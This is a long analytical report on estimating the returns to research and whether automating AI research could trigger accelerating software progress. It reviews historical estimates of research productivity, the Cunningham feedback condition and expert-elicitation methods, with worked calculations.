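Stockfish, an open-source chess program, shows how large the naive method's error can be. Erdil and his co-authors measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, which gives a naive estimate of 2.4 for r. When they fitted a version of the research feedback equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is slightly below the threshold of 1, although the data do not rule out a value of 1.

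### Chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known evidence from outside software. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and finds that research productivity was falling in every case it examined.

In the 2017 working version of their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in computer chips and by about 5% a year in seeds for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. It fell at a similar rate in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, where they measured progress by lives saved. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

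r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. If a technology improves at a constant rate, its research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. Dividing the 35% yearly growth in chip density by the 6.8% yearly fall in research productivity therefore gives an r of about 5. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. The same percentage increase in effort produced far more progress in chips than in the US economy as a whole. By the same reasoning, in agriculture or medicine, where research productivity falls by 5% a year, r is above 1 only if the technology improves by more than 5% a year.

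The economists could study only fields where they could match the research to its results. They gave up on studying the price of light because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all lowered it, and they did not know how to count that research. AI has the same problem, since its progress draws on chip design, mathematics and general software engineering.

### Estimates for software

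Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the overall pace of progress in each of four other software fields. They started from a very wide prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on each field's figure. They measured effort by the number of published authors, as they had for image recognition.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r by the naive method | Median r after updating | 90% interval |
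|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions are compatible) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

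All four medians exceed 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The data for SAT solvers are also some of the roughest. Their two-year doubling time is based on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Erdil and colleagues call these results tentative. With a single figure per field, nobody can check whether the equation fits. The intervals are valid only if it does and if the number of authors is the right measure of effort, so the real uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

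### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relies most on the image-recognition estimate and concludes that r is probably above 1 for AI research. They add that a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI suggests r is at least as high for language models. But they caution that the published figure covers efficiency in training models, not in running them.

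Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust that figure for a developer that has automated its research and has a fixed amount of compute.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency of image recognition | Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | Multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training stage | Multiply by 1.45 | 4 |
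| Compute for experiments stops growing | Reduce by a quarter | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | Multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | Subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

The adjustment for capability depends on how a doubling of software is defined. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a value of 2 for their estimate.

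The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, but some of that progress may have come from algorithms that work only on larger hardware. OpenAI measured the compute needed for a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero over ten tenfold gains in software efficiency, and that three of those gains will have happened by 2030.

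The final value is close to the starting value only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The two upward steps together multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward steps then reduce the result by about 70%. Changing one step can determine whether growth accelerates. The final r is 1.02 if a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, 1.5 if it is worth 2.5, and 0.6 if it is worth only one.

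Davidson and Houlden allow for this by drawing r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1, so their statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate at first follows from the range they chose and is not a separate finding.

### The adjustment for compute

The reduction for experimental compute deserves particular scrutiny. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research input is labour to the power α multiplied by compute to the power 1−α, and their median for α is 0.5. If both inputs grew steadily in the past, the equation gives

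g_A / g_L = r · [1 + ((1−α)/α) · (g_C / g_L)]

where g_A, g_L and g_C are the growth rates of efficiency, labour and experimental compute, and r is the return to labour when compute is fixed. The naive method measures the left side, so it credits researchers with progress that also depended on more chips. If compute grew only as fast as the number of researchers, the bracket equals 2 and the historical figure should be halved. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by a quarter. Halving it instead, and leaving the other steps unchanged, would give a final r of 0.8, so growth would fade.

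They have two reasons for the smaller reduction. Work on systems after the main training stage depends less on experiments, and developers can't run more experiments near the size of their largest models than they could before.

If the number of useful experiments has not grown, the historical figure hardly needs reducing. But Whitfill and Wu's estimate of a near-zero elasticity of substitution between labour and compute rests on the same assumption, and it implies that a huge supply of AI researchers would be short of experiments whatever the value of r. Davidson and Houlden's simulation avoids this problem by setting the elasticity to 1, which they acknowledge is an important assumption. It is inconsistent to use the scarcity of large experiments to justify a high r and then ignore that scarcity when adding the AI researchers.

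### Whether other fields resemble automated AI research

An estimate of the return to research in one field is a good guide to another if research input means the same thing in both, similar bottlenecks limit progress, and the level of effort in the new case falls within the historical range. AI research doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

In the historical data, research input usually means the work of human researchers. Counting published authors measures that input only roughly, because their average ability may have changed and companies do not publish all their work. In an automated laboratory, the input is the work of AI systems running on a stock of chips. Stockfish has the most detailed record, but its input is the number of tests, so 0.83 estimates the return to running more experiments. That may differ from the return to having more people think of experiments.

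The bottlenecks also differ, because the people who joined image-recognition research during the 2010s could use ever more compute, whereas Davidson and Houlden's AI researchers have to share a fixed amount. A correction for this difference is possible in principle, but its size is uncertain enough that it could move r across the threshold.

Research effort in chips rose 18-fold over more than four decades. In image recognition, the number of authors grew by a factor of nearly 600 in a decade, based on the doubling time above. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as the point at which each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, already more than the whole decade of growth in image recognition.

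In their illustration of what might follow, the number of such systems grows from 30,000 to 30 million and each thinks four times as fast as before, so labour grows another 4,000-fold. No field in the historical data has had comparable growth.

### More researchers or different ones

The hardest difference to allow for is that AI systems doing research may not resemble additional human researchers at all. When a field doubles in size, it gains people with different training and ideas. Additional copies of one AI system share the same blind spots and may all try the same approach, so a large group of them could duplicate more work than a human group of the same size.

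Some differences point the other way. People who join a booming field late may be less able than those who founded it, whereas copies of an AI are all equally able. AI can also think faster, which speeds up work without adding anyone to coordinate with. Davidson and Houlden's model reflects this by applying the penalty for duplicated effort only to the number of researchers. At their median values, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, so progress is about 15 times as fast in total. If the model treated the combined 900-fold increase as extra people working in parallel, progress would be 7.7 times as fast.

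Davidson and Houlden of Forethought agree that such systems will have very different strengths and weaknesses from people, so they measure AI researchers by their effect. They count research as automated once AI speeds it up as much as their 30 fast copies of each researcher would, however it does so. In an earlier report, Forethought likewise allowed that the first systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed, so the difference would delay a large AI workforce but not prevent one.

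This is a reasonable answer about the starting point, which the modeller can set by definition. It does less to justify the value of r afterwards. Each later doubling of training efficiency has to help research as much as doubling the number of copies, and the only evidence about how the two compare comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human workers. If new algorithms made AI much better at writing code but hardly better at choosing experiments, measured training efficiency would double on schedule while useful research labour grew more slowly, and the historical r would be too high.

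### Duplicated effort

Modellers who can estimate only λ/β from their data need another source for λ, the penalty for working in parallel. One source is *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-regression of results from earlier studies. According to Erdil and colleagues, it shows fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Davidson and Houlden cite it for this effect and use a median λ of 0.6.

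Economists who estimate the return to research typically measure research by spending or staff numbers, and its results by patents or national productivity. Their estimates vary widely with method. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values for one of the exponents in the equations relating research to its results. The values from a single paper by Porter and Stern range from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the model. Averaging many such results gives a more stable number, but it still describes research done by human institutions.

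The software data are too imprecise to confirm a λ of 0.6 or count against it. Erdil and colleagues' median values of λ for the four fields in the table lie between 1.3 and 2.1, all above Ord's ceiling of 1, but the 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

### How errors in the input distort r

Because the growth of research effort is the denominator of r, overestimating that growth makes r too low, and vice versa. In image recognition, r would be 1 if effort had actually doubled every nine months instead of every 13, and 2 if it had doubled every 18 months. Both kinds of mistake are plausible. A count limited to a new specialism grows quickly because it starts from almost nothing, which makes r look too low. A count of people that omits growing compute, or ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, makes r look too high.

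These mistakes matter more in short records. Undercounting the researchers by half at the start of the image-recognition data adds one false doubling of effort, which lowers r from 1.45 to 1.31 over ten years. Over two years, the same miscount lowers r to 0.94, which changes the conclusion from acceleration to fading growth. If the undercount comes at the end of the two years instead, r rises to 3.2.

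Irregular errors in measuring research effort make statistical fits underestimate λ. If changes in patent law make patent counts fluctuate, for example, effort measured by patents will seem to have little influence on progress. Progress can also affect effort, since researchers may move into a field because it is already advancing quickly. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this in the chess data.

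Errors in measuring progress matter just as much, since nobody observes efficiency directly. Two published estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978 differ by more than three percentage points a year, mainly because they use different figures for national output. The lower estimate would give an r close to zero.

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

Researchers need data in which effort changes while efficiency stays about the same to estimate λ, and data in which efficiency changes while effort stays the same to estimate β. In most records, both rise together. Under a rule of thumb from Erdil and colleagues, if log effort and log efficiency have a correlation of ρ, a series contains only 1−ρ² times as much information about the separate exponents as it would if they were uncorrelated.

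For the US economy ρ is about 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. The fit gives a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, and a β of 5.42 with a standard error of about 2.5. The ratio λ/β is estimated much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but this assumes that λ is positive. The data do not exclude a λ of zero at the usual level of statistical significance, so on their own they are only weak evidence that more research raised productivity at all.

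AI's record is much shorter. By the same rule, ten yearly measurements with that correlation would contain about as much information as half an independent observation.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the chess data, because the number of tests rose and fell while the program kept improving. λ and β could therefore be estimated separately, at 0.39 and 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1. Researchers could create such variation deliberately by giving AI agents, in groups of different sizes, the same program to improve. Comparing how fast the groups progressed from that starting point would measure λ, and following a group of constant size as improvements became scarcer would measure β. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also recommends targeted experiments over further analysis of weak historical data. Small programs may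 have different exponents from frontier AI, but in these experiments the research would at least be done by AI agents, with a known amount of effort.

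## Estimating the strength of the loop from current AI data

Past research by people gives only indirect evidence about a loop in which AI does part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength from data on current AI models and the companies that build them. Two of them explain in a METR note (2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities, already growing rapidly, to accelerate. Their rough answer is that the loop is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration, but some of the estimates they list would change that answer.

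### The condition

The calibration combines staff, experimental compute and inference compute (here, compute for running AI systems on research) into one quantity, research effort. It assumes that all three inputs interact in the same way with the improvements already found, so data on human research can also be used for AI. Acceleration then sustains itself if

r · u · k > 1

Here r is the return to research. The response of research effort to capability, u, is the increase in the natural logarithm of effort per ECI point, so a u of 0.10 means about 10% more effort per point. The response of capability to efficiency, k, is the number of ECI points a developer gains when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1, or efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

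The condition follows from the research feedback equation, in which efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to R^λ · A^(−β), where R is research effort. When A rises by 1 per cent, effort rises by u · k per cent. This raises the growth rate by λ · u · k per cent, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it by β per cent. Growth accelerates if λ · u · k exceeds β, and dividing by β gives the condition. In the fully automated case discussed earlier, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so u · k is 1 and the condition depends only on r.

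The product covers only the research loop. The paper's fuller models add one positive term for the economic loop and another for AI research that makes inference cheaper, so a product below 1 does not rule out acceleration from all the loops together.

### The return to research

The calibration estimates r by the naive method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by that of research effort, g_R. The research feedback equation shows when this is valid:

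rate of change of ln g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and g_A/g_R equals λ/β, which is r.

Cunningham and colleagues set g_A at ln 3, meaning that efficiency triples each year. They take this figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). For g_R, they average the growth rates of the research inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. These weights are correct if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they set g_R at ln 3 too, which makes r equal to 1.

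The two growth rates come from different periods and cover different work. The efficiency data run from 2012 to 2023 and include only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The staff figures start in 2022 and include everyone at the company, so they also count people who improve models after pre-training. Even if growth was balanced in both periods, the ratio of the two rates need not equal r.

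Growth may also have stopped being balanced. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. When effort suddenly grows faster, g_A/g_R at first underestimates r because efficiency takes time to respond. For example, if λ and β are both 0.6, the true r is 1. If effort then goes from tripling to growing tenfold each year, g_A/g_R immediately drops from 1 to 0.48 and is still only 0.78 a year later.

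### The response of capability to efficiency

Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the ECI scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. How much a point raises a model's expected score depends on the test. Going from 145 to 150 raises it from 48% to 72% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on the benchmark WeirdML. The choice of scale does not affect the condition, because k is measured in points and u per point, so the unit cancels.

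Cunningham and his co-authors estimate k by comparing the ECI scores of many models with the logarithm of their training compute, which gives a slope of about 6.5. This slope measures only the effect of compute, so they assume that efficiency has the same effect. That assumption holds if capability depends only on the product of compute and efficiency. They acknowledge that it may not hold if algorithms save more compute at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

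A slope across different models may also be too high, because later models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, avoids this by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe. The average slope for these families, converted to ECI points, is about 4.

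The current scores from Epoch AI are consistent with either value. If training compute is proportional to model size, the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters imply a k of 6.6, while the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models imply 3.5. If k falls as models improve, efficiency could accelerate without capability accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues consider k roughly constant, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

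### The threshold for research effort

With r at 1 and k at 6.5, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and his co-authors have almost no direct evidence on u, so they make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of uplift at that time were not conclusively above zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a 4-fold uplift from Claude. If research effort also rose 4-fold, u is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09. They conclude that the loop was below the threshold over this period, and they think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high.

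The 4-fold figure comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap ends at Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were as capable as Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, the gap would be 21 points and u would be 0.07.

The 0.09 figure is also an average since early 2025, whereas the condition depends on the current response. In the two Anthropic surveys discussed earlier, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The highest ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 8 points in seven months, so those answers imply a recent u of about 0.14, which is almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think u is probably rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

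### Faster efficiency growth

Threefold growth is one of the lower estimates in the paper's list. The highest is tenfold a year, which Anson Ho, a co-author of the threefold estimate, gives as his best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His estimate covers every stage of training, so it matches total research effort better than a figure for pre-training alone. Ho gives an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold and considers the evidence "pretty shoddy".

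Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of 3.5-fold and the Rosetta Stone paper's estimate of 6-fold fall between these two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The table shows the result of putting each figure into the condition, with research effort still tripling each year and k at 6.5. The paper does not include this calculation.

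| Yearly growth of efficiency | r | u must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.094 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.073 |

At tenfold growth, the threshold falls below the uplift estimate of 0.087, so the same data imply that the loop is strong enough. The result changes at about sevenfold growth, which is well inside Ho's interval.

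However, tenfold growth and a k of 6.5 do not fit together well. They imply that better software alone adds 15 ECI points a year, but the highest score has risen by only 14 a year from all causes, including more compute. Changing k alone would not give an independent result either, because researchers who infer efficiency growth from benchmark scores divide the points gained through software by k. A lower k then means faster efficiency growth, and the product r · k stays the same. The condition can therefore be written without k:

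u > g_R / (ECI points gained per year from better software)

The Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate is that software adds about 7 points a year when compute is fixed. This gives a threshold of 0.155, almost the same as Cunningham's, even though Ho and colleagues found efficiency growing twice as fast. The paper's full range of about 2 to 12 points gives thresholds from 0.46 down to 0.09.

For the 4-fold uplift to be enough, software would have to add at least 12.7 points a year, about 90% of the recent rise in the highest score. Software may be contributing that much to the latest models, since Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. But this is a much stronger claim than a reader might expect to make by choosing a different estimate from the paper's list.

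Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, the loop is too weak if effort grows more than 3.7-fold a year. OpenAI's report suggests this could easily happen. If research inference kept growing 100-fold every six months and everything else tripled each year, effort would grow 3.7-fold once inference reached about 2.5% of spending. No input can grow 100-fold every six months for long, and the ratio g_A/g_R understates r during such a surge, so this calculation mainly shows how little extra growth is needed to change the result.

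Ho finds a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence, because much of the measured progress may have come from using a few algorithms with more compute.

### Uplift and research effort

The 4-fold uplift applies only to people's work, while u covers all research effort, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that effort responds less than uplift does, but they do not adjust the 0.09 for this.

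The difference could be large. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounts for a constant third of research effort, a 4-fold uplift raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Then u is only 0.03, well below every threshold in the table. With the recent survey answers, u is about 0.05.

This correction could be too large, since AI may also make experiments more productive, for example by writing faster code or spotting a failing run early. A survey about how fast people work would miss much of that benefit. Still, the correction reduces u by two thirds, while raising efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold halves the threshold.

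The quality of workers' self-reports is a separate problem, which records of finished work only partly solve. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, of the days when people contributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share with very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. A modest general increase in productivity can multiply the number of exceptional days, so this rise does not mean that contributors became four times as productive.

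### Estimating u from spending

Cunningham and his co-authors suggest another way to estimate u that needs no survey. They measure AI labour as K · C^γ, where K is inference compute and C is capability, defined so that each ECI point multiplies it by about 2.7. The exponent γ compares having better AI researchers with having more of them. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by S_K per cent, where S_K is the share of research spending that goes on inference. This gives

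u = γ · S_K

They estimate γ from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which found that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. With k at 6.5, a tenfold increase in training compute raises ECI by 15 points, so γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a more recent example. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens (small units of text a model processes) to match what models with ten times the training compute achieved with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, near the low end of the range.

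Nobody outside the companies knows S_K, but the formula shows how large it would have to be.

| Inference share of research spending | u if γ is 0.15 | u if γ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.15 |

Companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on inference to reach the original threshold of 0.15, and about a quarter to reach the threshold for tenfold efficiency growth. The spending method would match the unadjusted uplift estimate of 0.087 only if inference's share were 29% to 58%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low. At 10%, the spending method gives a u of at most 0.03, about the same as the uplift estimate after adjusting for labour's share. Because the two methods use different data, this agreement is evidence that the loop is well below the threshold.

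However, γ may be too low for research. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 makes one copy of the newer model worth 11 to 120 copies of the older one. That range may be reasonable for exam questions, where a weaker model can try many times. But for a long research project that the weaker model cannot complete at all, the newer model could be worth far more copies.

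The spending share may also be too low. A company that increases inference 100-fold in six months was probably spending too little on it at the start, or found it far more useful by the end. Either way, average past spending would understate what additional AI labour now contributes.

### Data that companies could publish

AI companies already have, or could collect, most of the data needed to settle these questions. The table follows Cunningham and colleagues' requests.

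| Quantity | What outsiders know | What a company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Total headcount, including people who do no research | Researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
| Experimental compute | A few estimates of its share of compute, but not of all research spending | Spending by research area and year |
| Inference compute for research | Almost nothing about its share of spending | Spending by research area and year |
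| Total research spending | Estimates of compute spending at several companies, with no series over time | Yearly spending and an index of input prices |
| Algorithmic progress since 2024 | Uncertain estimates of training compute | Compute used for each new model, including later training stages |
| Effect of capability on research | Mostly surveys and coding records | Randomized tests of productivity, and the share of technical advances made by AI |

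The price index matters because compute gets cheaper while wages do not, so growth in spending alone would not show how fast research effort was growing. A company could publish much of this without revealing its total budget, because the condition uses only growth rates and spending shares. The inference share would be especially useful, because a share of 5% would make the spending method's estimate of u very low, while 40% would bring it close to the disputed thresholds.

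Knowing how much compute recent models were trained on would help separate software progress from progress due to larger training runs. If software contributed only half of the 14 points a year, the threshold would return to about 0.16.

A randomized test could measure u directly by giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing how much research they complete. If the models were one point apart, the test would have to distinguish the gain of about 17% required by the original threshold from the 9% gain implied by the uplift estimate. If they were five points apart, the corresponding gains would be 2.2-fold and 1.5-fold, which a small trial could tell apart more easily.

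A wider gap between the models makes the effect easier to see, but it averages over a longer period in which u may have changed. Adjacent releases are too close for a precise test. In Epoch AI's current scores, Opus 4.8 is only 1.8 points above Opus 4.7, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. A company could repeat the trial with each major release, always using a control model about five points lower, to see whether u is rising towards the threshold.

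## Asking experts for values that cannot be measured

Better company data would narrow many of these ranges, but no company can yet measure how fast research goes once AI does all of it. Modellers estimate that speed using their own judgement or other people's. Risk analysts have developed careful methods for collecting such judgements, but AI modellers have so far used only parts of these methods.

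### From a judgement to a model input

The analyst first defines the quantity so precisely that two experts with the same beliefs would give the same number. "How much will AI speed up research?" is too vague, because one expert may picture a coding assistant and another a fully automated laboratory. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by defining full automation, with 30 fast AI copies for every human researcher, and asking how much faster software would then improve than it did from 2020 to 2024.

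Each expert next gives quantiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the analyst fits a distribution to them. If an expert answers 2, 8 and 32, a lognormal curve through these points leaves a 5% chance that the speed-up exceeds 32. Treating 2 and 32 as hard limits rules out a speed-up above 32. The expert may never have thought about the difference, so a careful analyst shows them the fitted curve and asks whether it looks right.

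The analyst also has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert expects a speed-up of 2 to 4 times and another expects 16 to 32 times. Averaging the ends of their ranges on a logarithmic scale gives about 6 to 11 times, which lies outside both experts' ranges. Drawing half of the simulation runs from each expert's range preserves the disagreement.

### Test questions

Analysts can give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. In the classical model, a protocol developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts answer test questions along with the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

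If an expert's percentiles are reliable, about 5% of the true answers fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above that. Cooke measures the mismatch between these expected shares, p, and the actual shares, s:

I = Σ s_i · ln(s_i / p_i)

With N test questions, the analyst looks up 2·N·I in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is the expert's score, roughly the probability that a perfectly reliable expert would do at least this badly by chance.

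Suppose four out of ten true answers lie outside an expert's 90% range, two on each side, and the other six are split evenly around the median. Then I is 0.31 and the score is 0.10. With the same proportions over 20 questions, the score is 0.006. If the analyst drops everyone who scores below 0.05, a common cutoff, this overconfident expert is kept after ten questions but dropped after 20. Each remaining expert's weight is the score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so nobody can get a high weight by giving very wide ranges.

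The method works only if skill at the test questions carries over to the real ones. For automated AI research, nobody has a set of 20 similar questions with known answers. Trials of what AI adds to people's work are among the closest substitutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how forecasters predicted the result of a randomized trial that tested whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. Such trials are slow and expensive, and this one concerned a different kind of work from AI research.

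Forecasts of AI benchmarks are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents predictions from regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. A modeller could give more weight to panel members who had forecast benchmark scores accurately. But someone who correctly expected fast progress could have been right because companies bought more compute than others expected, which is little evidence about the returns to research after automation. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would also score well in a period when progress is rapid.

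It is also unclear whether to weight answers by professional expertise. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts from the tournament with inputs to an Epoch AI model of AI timelines. A modeller who takes inputs from such a tournament at least knows how accurate the forecasters were on other questions.

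### Davidson and Houlden's judgements

Davidson and Houlden did not use a formal protocol. They collected evidence on each parameter and then chose the range themselves. For the initial speed-up, they had several estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers, asked about each source of gain separately | 28 |
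| Researchers asked how much a tenth of the compute would slow them down | 21 |
| Analysis of specific gains for *AI 2027* | 5 for a somewhat less capable system, 417 for a more capable one |
| Simple economic model | 15 |

The first two rows come from the same five people, but their answers differ almost threefold depending on how the interviewer asked the question. Individual answers about the total effect on AI progress ranged from 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden doubled the averages to convert them to software progress, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress.

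They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Every estimate in the table is higher than 8, except the one for a less capable system. They chose a lower value because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements. The reason is sensible, but none of the sources includes an estimate of how large the correction should be.

The second parameter, r, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, which they reached by adjusting estimates from past research. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning and assume that training the AI takes 10^28, so the AI would need a 10,000-fold gain to learn as efficiently as a person. They widen this to between 100-fold and a million-fold.

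They then list seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do, such as better data and direct communication between copies, and guess a factor for each. The low guesses multiply to 10^4 and the high ones to 10^14. They reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because it seems extreme and may count some gains twice. Including the gain needed to match people, they estimate that software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The largest gain they cite from historical data is about 100-fold in three years.

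A fourth parameter, which they consider less important, is how much faster progress becomes when parallel research labour doubles. They sample it separately from r and calculate β from the two. This keeps each run consistent with its sampled value of r, the quantity for which they have the best evidence, and so avoids the problem with drawing λ and β independently.

The Monte Carlo analysis gave a 57% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. Much of this comes directly from the judged speed-up. Three years of overall progress from software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If the pace simply stayed at its initial level, with no feedback and no limits, the chosen distribution would give these results by direct calculation:

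| Outcome | Published result | Constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts than for the one-year figures, which it hardly changes because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down or reach the limits. The 57% therefore depends more on the speed-up than on the feedback loop. Four of the estimates in the earlier table (10, 28, 21 and 15) have a geometric mean of about 17. Using that as the median speed-up, with the same relative width, raises the constant-pace figure from 60% to 88%.

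Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a radically new approach to AI. No run of their model could have reached that speed, because they allow at most 16 years of progress in total. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

### METR's pilot study

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. The experts had either done technical AI research or forecast AI progress. The acceleration would count if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

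The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training stage were most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

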